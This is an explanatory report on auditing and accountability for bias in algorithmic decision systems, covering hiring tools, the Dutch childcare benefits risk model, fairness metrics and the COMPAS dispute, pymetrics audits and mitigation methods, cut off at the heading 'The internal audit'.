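# Holding AI developers and users to account for bias: audits, responsible-development practices, legal compliance and their limits

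## How AI decisions become biased, and what accountability requires

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide whom to interview, lend to or investigate for fraud. Usually the system produces a score or a ranking, and a person or a fixed rule turns that into a decision. Bias here means that a system systematically treats or serves some groups of people differently in ways that the purpose of the decision does not justify. Such a difference can break the law when it follows a trait like race, sex, age or disability. People who share such a trait form a protected group.

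American lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer rejects applicants for being over fifty. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate impact is the more common worry with AI because few developers write a rule about race or sex into their software. It can occur without any intent to discriminate.

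Companies, researchers and governments have tried to address bias in AI decisions through testing, audits, lawsuits and product rules. These all aim to make somebody find disparities and correct them, which is hard partly because bias can arise in so many ways.

### Where bias enters a hiring tool

If a call-centre company buys software to rank job applicants, the organisation that built the software is the developer (or "provider" in the European Union's AI Act), and the company using it is the deployer.

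The developer first chooses what the software will predict. Nobody can measure "a good employee" directly, so the developer picks a stand-in, such as supervisors' ratings or whether a person stayed for a year. Any unfairness in the stand-in passes into the scores. Suppose mothers at the company left early more often because managers kept changing their shifts at short notice. Software that predicts who will stay then ranks mothers lower, and a developer who checks only for accuracy will see nothing wrong because the predictions are accurate.

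Past data can also introduce bias. Records of job performance cover only the people a company hired. If recruiters rejected most older applicants, the records include few older workers, and those few were probably not typical of older applicants. The records also do not show how the rejected applicants would have performed. Even a system trained on one company's applicants may be biased at another company with a different applicant pool.

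Deleting the columns for race and sex has only a limited effect on bias, because other variables, called proxies, carry the same information. A postcode can be a proxy for race, and a gap in employment can be a proxy for motherhood or illness. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, a review of research and law on hiring tools, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out that software can infer a disability from proxies without receiving it as an input. They also cite studies of video interviews in which a headscarf or an object in the background changed the personality score.

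Then the employer sets a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in who gets through. Suppose the scores of two groups follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average lies 0.3 standard deviations lower. If the employer advances everyone above the higher group's average, 50% of that group and 38% of the other get through, so the lower-scoring group advances at about three quarters of the higher group's rate. If the employer advances only those two standard deviations above that average, the shares are 2.3% and 1.1%, and the lower-scoring group advances at less than half the rate. The software is identical in both cases. (Comparisons of this kind are the basis of the impact ratio, the usual measure in hiring.)

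How recruiters use the ranking also matters. Some read every application and treat the score as a hint, while others read only the first twenty. Human review can't be relied on to remove bias. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which biased recommendations changed the decisions of the people who received them.

These sources of bias also combine. Employers often assemble a hiring system from several vendors' components, such as a parser that extracts facts from CVs, a ranking algorithm and a filter. For example, a parser might make the clerical error of misreading foreign date formats, which drops some jobs from an applicant's history. If the ranking algorithm then penalises employment gaps and the filter applies a strict cut-off, the system screens out immigrants, even though each vendor can truthfully report that its component contains no rule about where people come from.

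### What accountability requires

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a definition that political scientists have applied to governments, in which an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent, and impose sanctions. Kun's historical example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let 25 barons demand redress from the king of England and take it by force if he refused. Kun argues that there is no accountability without the power to sanction. Kun sometimes treats the AI as the agent, which does not work well for bias. A court cannot fine a ranking algorithm, so an organisation has to answer for it.

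Applied to bias, the definition raises four questions: who answers, to whom, against what standard, and with what consequence. An employer facing a discrimination suit answers to a court under a statute and may have to pay damages. People also call it accountability when a developer posts a bias test on its own website, even though the developer answers to no one in particular, chooses its own standard, and can leave out a bad result without penalty.

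Even a forum with real powers needs facts, and the facts about a hiring tool are spread among several parties. A rejected applicant can complain, but doesn't see the scoring method or the other applicants, and may not know that software was involved. The developer knows the algorithm but sees little of how each employer configures it or who applies there. The employer chooses the settings and knows who applies, but usually cannot inspect the algorithm and often receives only a high-level summary of it, despite bearing most of the legal liability. Regulators have enforcement powers but often struggle with the technology and the limits of their jurisdiction. Auditors have the skills to examine the tool but depend on others for access to it.

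Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that even with full cooperation no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong, because they base it on a reading of literature and legislation rather than an attempted audit, and cooperating parties could pool their records. There is a convincing case for the more modest claim that these parties often have no duty to share what they hold, and that vendors in particular have commercial reasons not to.

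Every accountability mechanism is supposed to prevent bias through the same four steps: someone detects a disparity, someone with the power to change the system learns of it, that person has to act or wants to, and someone checks that the fix worked. If any step is missing, the mechanism fails. If each step happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would happen about 41% of the time.

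In reality the links are not independent, so scrutiny after the fact can also prevent harm. A company that expects a heavy penalty will look harder for disparities. Kun, quoting the political scientist Mark Bovens, treats such anticipation as central to accountability, because organisations that foresee a bad verdict change their conduct before anyone delivers it.

People often confuse audits, impact assessments and conformity assessments. An audit assesses a system or organisation against stated expectations so that others can hold someone to account. An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system may harm and what the developer or deployer will do about it, which they usually produce before the system is used. In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale in the EU. A product that fails this assessment cannot lawfully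 go on sale there, but an audit or impact assessment can be ignored unless a law, a regulator or a customer attaches a consequence to it.

### A broken chain: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for low-income households, and later reclaims any excess. Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their benefits, often tens of thousands of euros per family. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the debts, evictions and divorces that followed. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

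That machinery included a "risk classification model". The junior finance minister responsible for benefits told parliament that Toeslagen ran it every month from April 2013 to November 2019 on new and amended applications for childcare and rent benefit (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). Developers at Toeslagen built it from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk score, and the highest-scoring applications each month went to caseworkers for a manual check. Caseworkers made the decisions, but according to Amnesty International nobody told them why a score was high.

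The model used several dozen indicators. The official list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, includes the distance from home to childcare, the number of house moves and the number of outstanding debts. Another indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, which is close to a textbook case of disparate treatment. The model also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number, the personal number that Dutch authorities issue to residents. Newly arrived immigrants have new numbers, so this technical-looking indicator can reflect recent immigration.

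Officials later compared the people the model selected with all recipients, in *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Among those selected for childcare benefit checks, 21% did not have Dutch nationality, against 4% of all childcare benefit recipients. Their average income was €14,948, against €38,485, and 23% had a partner, against 86%. They had held their citizen service numbers for a median of two years, against 28 years for all recipients. The officials noted that poorer families receive larger benefits and so risk larger repayments. This explains part of the skew towards low incomes but does little to justify including citizenship in the risk score.

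Families selected for a check could lose their entire benefit. Until the end of 2019, caseworkers applied the rules so strictly that a missing document, or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, could be enough. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official count, covers 26,054 childcare checks from 2014 to 2019. Caseworkers stopped the benefit in 39% of them and reduced it in 24%. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases that ended in a stop, caseworkers had asked for documents and sent no reminder. An unknown share of the apparent errors may therefore have been unanswered letters, so these figures don't prove that the model found real errors.

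The model caused less of the scandal than many retellings suggest. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected for childcare or rent benefit, about 5,500 are recognised victims, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The same official study compared case files and found no sign that caseworkers treated these people more harshly than those selected through other checks. This finding rests mainly on childcare benefit, because the comparison for rent benefit was unsuitable. It also does not clear the model, since a group that is selected disproportionately often bears more of the harm even when everyone selected is treated equally harshly.

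Toeslagen was both developer and deployer here, so no vendor could withhold information about the system. Still, the first people to raise the alarm were outsiders who had no access to the model but could see a pattern among the families they knew. A daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of those parents had foreign backgrounds, DutchNews.nl (2019) reported, and a childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed a tax official keeping records of parents with dual nationality. Both went to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

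The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* records that the tax authority received warnings in April and July 2017. The tax authority replied that July that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The model kept running every month, and in April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that this answer had been incorrect or incomplete.

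In July 2020 the regulator reported that the model's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and Toeslagen permanently abandoned the model that month. Early in 2021 the regulator said that it lacked the staff to finish its investigation in time to issue a fine, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It eventually fined the finance ministry €2.75 million for three violations, with poor cooperation counting against the ministry, as Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) told parliament that December. Andre Walter, a data protection lawyer at Pinsent Masons, questioned how much such a fine can mean, since taxpayers fund it and the money returns to the general government budget. The cabinet's fall was a far heavier consequence, but it came after Toeslagen had stopped using the model and was a response to the scandal as a whole.

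Toeslagen removed citizenship from the model in October 2018. In November 2019, officials checked the thousand highest childcare risk scores from one month of that year and found that 21% of those applicants lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of everyone else. The samples are not identical, but the gap is about the same as in the figures for the whole period. Removing the variable apparently changed very little, because the remaining indicators gave high scores to much the same people.

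Toeslagen's data protection impact assessment recorded that the citizen service number indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The government released the assessment and the model only in November 2021, at parliament's request, with Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021). Ministers first pointed out the link with nationality to parliament in a letter in April 2022. In the same letter, they corrected an assurance from four months earlier by disclosing that other anti-fraud teams had also used the risk scores, in some cases until July 2020.

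## How bias is measured, and why the measures disagree

The simplest kind of bias measurement uses only two facts about each person, their group and the system's decision. Dutch officials used this kind when they compared the people their risk model had selected with all benefit recipients. Other measures also require the outcome, such as whether a flagged claim contained an error. A system can look fair on one measure and badly biased on another, and in most realistic cases no developer can satisfy all of them at once.

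### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

In hiring, analysts usually start with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances. They divide each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ most-selected group's selection rate

Suppose the call centre's software advances 100 of 200 men and 19 of 50 women. The selection rates are 50% and 38%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

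The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978, and its official standing is now uncertain. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio remains a useful measurement whatever happens to the guidelines.

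One more successful woman at the call centre would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8, so the result could easily be luck. Analysts check this with a two-sample z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ q (1 − q) (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and q is the selection rate of both groups combined. The top of the fraction is the observed gap between the rates, and the bottom is the typical size of a gap produced by chance. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is 1.96 or more, or −1.96 or less, because chance would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time if the tool really selected both groups at the same rate. At the call centre, q is 0.476 and z is 1.52, so the gap isn't significant. With the same selection rates but twice as many applicants, z would be 2.15 and the gap would be significant.

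With very large samples, by contrast, the test finds gaps significant even when they are too small to matter much. If an employer advances 50% of 10,000 men and 47% of 10,000 women, z is 4.2, but the impact ratio is 0.94. Analysts therefore often look for adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also significant.

The demographic parity gap uses the same data but subtracts one selection rate from the other instead of dividing. This choice can change which tool looks more biased. A tool that advances 4% of one group and 2% of another has a gap of two percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.5. A tool that advances 90% and 75% has a gap of fifteen points and an impact ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the tool rejects the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

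### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates leave out whether the decisions were correct. Measures that include this are easiest to explain with a fraud model that flags benefit claims for investigation:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest claimants whom the model flags.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of fraudulent claimants whom the model misses.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged claimants who really are fraudulent. If it is the same in every group, the model has predictive parity.
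- Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a cut-off. A score is calibrated across groups if claimants with the same score are equally likely to be fraudulent, whichever group they belong to.

An honest claimant would care about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being flagged despite having done nothing wrong. The positive predictive value matters more to an investigator, because it is the chance that a flagged file really has something wrong with it. Even a good model may not treat groups equally on both measures, although they sound nearly the same.

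Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that it usually can't. The proof uses only the definitions above and the base rate p, the share of a group that is actually fraudulent.

Take a group of N people. It contains pN fraudulent claimants and (1 − p)N honest ones. The model catches a share 1 − FNR of the fraudulent claimants, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. Since a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of honest people whom the model flags, and dividing by the number of honest people, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

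FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

N cancels out. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors are the same for both groups and the first differs, so the false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a model that never flags an honest person, in which case PPV is 1 and both false positive rates are zero. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a human caseworker.

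Suppose a fraud-detection model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates of fraud are 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people commit fraud. The model catches 350 of them and also flags 150 of the 500 honest people, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, 300 people commit fraud. The model catches 210 of them and also flags 90 of the 700 honest people, a false positive rate of 12.9%. An honest member of the first group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

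A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 12.9%, but its PPV or FNR would have to change. If PPV stays at 0.7, the equation gives an FNR of 0.7, so the model would miss 70% of that group's fraud instead of 30%. Requiring equal selection rates would not resolve the conflict, because even a perfect model would flag 50% of one group and 30% of the other.

Calibration runs into a similar conflict. Chouldechova describes a result by Kleinberg and others showing that, when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score cannot give both groups the same average score among people who turn out fraudulent and also the same average among people who turn out honest. Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity either. One group's scores may cluster just above the cut-off while another group's are spread much higher, so flagged people in the second group are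 more likely to be fraudulent.

### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was responding to a public argument over COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The company Northpointe developed it, and Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' scores there with their later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated every score from 5 to 10 as "higher risk", because Northpointe labelled only scores from 1 to 4 as low.

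ProPublica published the underlying counts, which give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Scored as higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. White defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than Black defendants who did so to have received a low score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False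 Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, accused ProPublica of faulty statistics and found the score well calibrated in their own test.

Both sides could be right about their own measure, because the base rates differ. Even if COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the equation shows that the false positive rate would have been 27.5% for white defendants and 44.8% for Black defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported would have remained. Moving the cut-off doesn't help much either, since Chouldechova found that the imbalance persisted at a cut-off of 7, which some critics of ProPublica preferred.

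*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a data-processing error had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's sample. Correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

A deeper problem is that the base rates measure arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the twelve-point difference in base rates reflects policing. A score could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit crimes. The equation holds for any outcome, including one measured with bias, so it can't show whether COMPAS was fair.

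Which measure should count most depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone with a high-risk score a heavier penalty. If that penalty were 60 days in jail and everyone else went free, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not have been arrested again would spend an average of 27 days in jail, compared with 14 for their white counterparts. When a flag leads to detention, there is a strong case for giving the false positive rate the most weight, because it tracks harm to people who would have done nothing wrong. If a high score instead led to an offer of drug treatment or housing, missing someone who needed help might be the worse mistake.

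Employers can rarely choose which measure to use. A hiring tool's false negative rate is the share of capable applicants it rejects, but employers have no performance records for rejected applicants. This is partly why bias tests in hiring mostly use selection rates, which employers can calculate from the records they have.

### What averaging hides

Even selection rates can mislead when an analyst combines different jobs. Suppose one vendor's tool screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job:

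| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 500 of 1,000 | 650 of 1,000 | 0.77 (against A) |
| Finance job | 600 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.75 (against B) |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

The results for each job fail the four-fifths rule by a statistically significant margin, but the pooled results show no disparity. Favoring group A for the finance job does not help a member of group A who wanted the warehouse job.

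Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose the tool advances 60% of applicants from either group for one job and 20% for another. If 800 of group A's 1,000 applicants choose the easier job and 800 of group B's 1,000 choose the harder one, the tool advances 520 people from group A and 280 from group B. The pooled ratio of selection rates is 0.54, although the ratio within each job is 1.

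### The pymetrics study

pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tests, gave independent researchers the data to see how much this matters in practice. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics allowed the company to remove confidential information before publication but not to block the findings.

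Applicants to these positions play online games intended to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers treated any score below 0.5 as "do not recommend". About 42% of applications scored below 0.5. The researchers did not see the employers' final decisions, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so presumably few applicants without a recommendation got an interview.

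With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black-to-White ratio is about 0.90, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under the rule.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. Because hundreds of tests will produce some positive results by chance, the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of flagged positions are false alarms. This left 82 positions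 (10.6%).

Those positions attracted 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions, probably in part because the significance test detects disparities more easily where many people apply. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

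After the correction, adverse impact against Black applicants was more common in computing and mathematical positions (8 of 48) than in sales positions (2 of 64).

In an interview for Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), co-author Sarah Bana described a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and said the study found roughly this pattern. The published results are more lopsided. Only 4 positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, so the disparities did not simply cancel out. Black applicants did worse overall, and far worse in some jobs than the average suggests.

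The method probably exaggerates the disparities a little, because it compares the groups in each position with whichever has the highest selection rate, and the highest of several noisy rates tends to be high partly by luck. The 0.8 threshold and the correction make it unlikely that this explains most of the 82 positions.

### Why an earlier audit found no problem

pymetrics had tried to prevent exactly this result. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company tests each model before an employer uses it. It keeps a separate set of data, typically from more than 10,000 past players who reported their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group. It runs the new model on these players and calculates impact ratios at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. If any ratio is too low, staff search for a different combination of game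 features that predicts well with less disparity. If they find none, they rework the choice of model employees with the client or abandon the model.

A team from Northeastern University audited this process in summer 2020. pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before seeing the findings. The auditors examined the source code and the records of seven completed models, including the full data for one. They confirmed that the code calculated the ratios correctly and that the models did not train on race or gender. They tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated employee data, but failed. A data scientist could have uploaded a model without running the checks, but company procedure required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*,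 Wilson, Mislove and colleagues said they were comfortable stating that pymetrics had passed.

That conclusion is compatible with the later findings, because the auditors checked only whether pymetrics carried out its own test faithfully on its own reference players. They agreed in advance not to question the choice of test, and they left out the company's annual checks on models already in use. The people who apply for a particular job in a particular city can differ a great deal from an evenly balanced sample of past players, and even a small difference can make a model fail if it barely passed on the sample, at 0.81. Employers could also choose their own cut-offs. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed each model, so they could not establish which of these explanations matters most.

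Missing data makes the later results less certain too. About 60% of applicants in the study had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. New York City's mandatory bias audits have a similar gap. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the total adverse impact, because they had to leave out positions with too few applicants of known race and could not count affected people whose race was unknown. That is plausible for the totals, but the percentages could be off in either direction, because applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't.

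### Rejection across employers

An impact ratio for a single position also can't show whether the same people are being rejected everywhere they apply. Among applicants to four pymetrics positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. Among applicants to ten, 4% were. If each position independently rejected 42% of applicants at random, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues found a clear excess of applicants rejected everywhere after accounting for that. The 4% figure is based on only 522 of the 3.4 million applicants, those who applied to exactly ten positions.

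Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so an unlucky or distracted hour of play could affect almost a year of applications. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies that shared a model might believe they had two chances when they had one.

To see whether every model would reject the same person, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Everyone in the final sample of 939 received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Because people apply to far fewer than 495 jobs, the researchers also limited the simulation to models for positions that similar applicants had applied to. People then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

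Bommasani and colleagues attribute the pattern to reliance on a single vendor. In support, they cite an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, and repeated rejections occurred about as often as chance would predict. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the applicants to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers using entirely separate tests would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues have no measure of applicant quality, so they can't separate the vendor's influence from this ordinary agreement.

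### What no ratio shows

An employer that drew names from a hat would have an impact ratio near 1.0 for every large group, and would learn nothing about who could do the job. Selection rates contain no information about whether a tool predicts job performance. Neither pymetrics study filled that gap. Wilson and colleagues said that judging whether the games measured anything relevant to work was beyond their abilities as computer scientists, and Bommasani and colleagues had no performance data. This matters for fairness as well as for business, because a disparity is much harder to justify if the test that produces it doesn't identify better workers. (It also affects the employer's position in court.)

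Equal selection rates can even hide unequal treatment within a single job. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the totals. Ferrara proposes measuring how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then testing whether a second model can guess the person's group from those contributions alone. A typing test could fail this demanding check simply because one group had more typing experience, so a failure calls for investigation but doesn't prove the tool is unfair.

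All of these measures are unreliable for small groups. Suppose a tool advances half of 500 applicants from a large group, and only 20 people apply from a small one. Even if the tool treats both groups identically, the small group's impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about 13% of the time by chance. Using the z-test reduces such false alarms but misses serious disparities. The result would be significant only if the tool advanced five or fewer of the 20, an impact ratio of 0.5 or lower.

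Groups quickly become small when analysts combine traits. Wilson and colleagues agreed with pymetrics not to examine combinations such as Black women, on the grounds that the EEOC did not treat them as protected categories. In the later data, analysis by gender alone found little adverse impact, with 17 positions showing it against women and 1 against men. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35.4%. Both are well above the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, partly because the analysis compares each group with the highest of eight selection rates instead of four.

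Ferrara suggests using a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian methods, which express the remaining uncertainty directly, for small ones. The analyst can then state the smallest disparity that the data could have revealed. For a group of 20, that disparity might be very large. If an audit reports "no adverse impact found" without this figure, readers can't tell whether the tool is fair or there were too few applicants to detect a disparity.

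## What developers and deployers do themselves: testing, documentation and impact assessments

Developers and deployers do most of the work against bias, since they can change a system before it affects anyone. Guidance on responsible development calls for this work at every stage, from choosing what to predict to monitoring how people use the result. Most of it is voluntary in the United States, but the EU's AI Act legally requires several of these steps for hiring tools.

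### The usual steps

The choice of what to predict comes first, and a mistake here is the hardest to catch later. At the call centre, asking why mothers left sooner would have revealed the shift changes, which no accuracy test can do. Many organisations include such questions in an impact assessment. Microsoft's internal standard requires one for every AI system, with a review before development starts, according to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023).

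Next, the developer documents the data in a datasheet, which records where a dataset came from, how its makers collected it and what it is suited for. Computer scientists borrowed the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet should reveal unrepresentative records. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of celebrity photographs in which almost 78% of the people are 45 or younger, which is a warning to anyone who wants to use it on older faces. A datasheet for the call centre would note that the records cover only people the company hired, although it can't supply the missing data on other applicants.

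Testing by group should catch the effects of proxies. The developer runs the model on people whose records weren't used in training, then compares selection rates between groups, and error rates where outcomes are known. If employers will advance only the top 2% of applicants, the developer will learn little from results for the top half. Testing only the ranking algorithm will also miss faults elsewhere in the system, such as a parser that garbles foreign dates. To find that kind of fault, a developer can submit two CVs that differ only in date format and compare the scores.

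If the tests reveal a disparity, the developer tries to reduce it and then writes a model card, which describes how the model works, its makers' assumptions, its performance for different groups and its intended use. The card's main purpose is to help prevent people from using the model in the wrong setting. For example, if a bank reads that a vendor tested its tool only on warehouse applicants, the bank has a reason to test it again.

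Someone then has to approve the release. This step is meant to keep the organisation from using a system with a known disparity on applicants just to meet a deadline. It works best if the approver can refuse and if the organisation set the maximum acceptable disparity before anyone saw the results.

Monitoring after release should catch problems that depend on the real applicants and recruiters, such as a harsh cut-off or recruiters reading only the first twenty names. It matters even when models are tested before release, because pymetrics tested every model and still had adverse impact in dozens of positions. Monitoring is awkward to organise because the employer has the applicant records but the vendor is the one who can fix the model.

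### Three ways to reduce a disparity

Suppose the call centre's training records cover 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women stayed for a year. The developer trains a model on these records and tests it on 100 male and 100 female applicants. At a cut-off score of 60, the model advances 50 men and 35 women, an impact ratio of 0.70.

One remedy is to reweight the data, so that some records count for more than others in training. Each record's weight is the number of people who would be in its category if staying had nothing to do with sex, divided by the number who really are. Half of the 200 employees stayed, so each category would contain 50 people:

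| | Actual number | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Men who stayed | 60 | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 |
| Men who left | 40 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 |
| Women who stayed | 40 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 |
| Women who left | 60 | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 |

In the weighted records, half of each group stayed, so a proxy that carries information only about sex no longer helps the model predict who will stay.

The developer can instead constrain the training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest error. Constrained training can add a penalty for unequal treatment and look for the lowest value of

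error + λ × gap in selection rates

where λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the developer will trade for a smaller gap. Suppose the original model is wrong about 20% of people, with a gap of 15 percentage points. Another model is wrong about 22% but advances 45 men and 40 women, a gap of 5 points. If λ is 0.5, the original model's total is 0.275 and the other's is 0.245, so training selects the second. If λ is below 0.2, it selects the original.

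Finally, the developer can change the cut-off without changing the model. If eight women scored between 55 and 60, a cut-off of 55 for women would advance 43 women and raise the impact ratio to 0.86. But US employment law forbids separate cut-offs by sex. A cut-off of 50 for everyone might advance 70 men and 58 women, a ratio of 0.83, but recruiters would have 128 people to interview instead of 85.

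None of these methods fixes a bad target. If mothers leave because of the shifts, a reweighted model will recommend more mothers, but they will still leave, so the call centre would do better to change the shifts. The apparent loss of accuracy can also be misleading. If the target is a supervisor's rating and supervisors underrate women, a model that departs from the ratings may score as less accurate but be closer to the truth.

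### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Developers can sometimes reduce a disparity without losing much accuracy, because many different models can predict an outcome about equally well while selecting different people. In a search for a less discriminatory alternative, they look among these models for one with a smaller disparity.

The developer first writes down what the model is for, how to measure its performance and how much performance the business could give up. Then the developer trains many candidate models, perhaps several hundred, by removing or replacing variables, changing the target, reweighting the data or trying different values of λ. The developer measures each candidate's performance and impact ratio on the same held-out data, discards those that perform too poorly and picks the remaining model with the smallest disparity. That model needs another test on fresh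 data, since the best of several hundred results is usually partly due to luck.

Whether a developer finds an alternative depends on what counts as performing "about as well". Suppose the best model, when comparing one person who stayed with one who left, ranks the pair correctly 74% of the time and has an impact ratio of 0.70. Another model manages 73%, with a ratio of 0.84. The second model counts as an alternative if the developer allows a loss of one percentage point, but not if the limit is half a point. The search also has no natural stopping point, so a developer who wants to find no alternative can train fewer models. Records of the search are therefore almost as important as its result. The vendor pymetrics searched in this way when a client's model failed its checks, but few vendors have let outsiders examine how they search.

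### The internal audit
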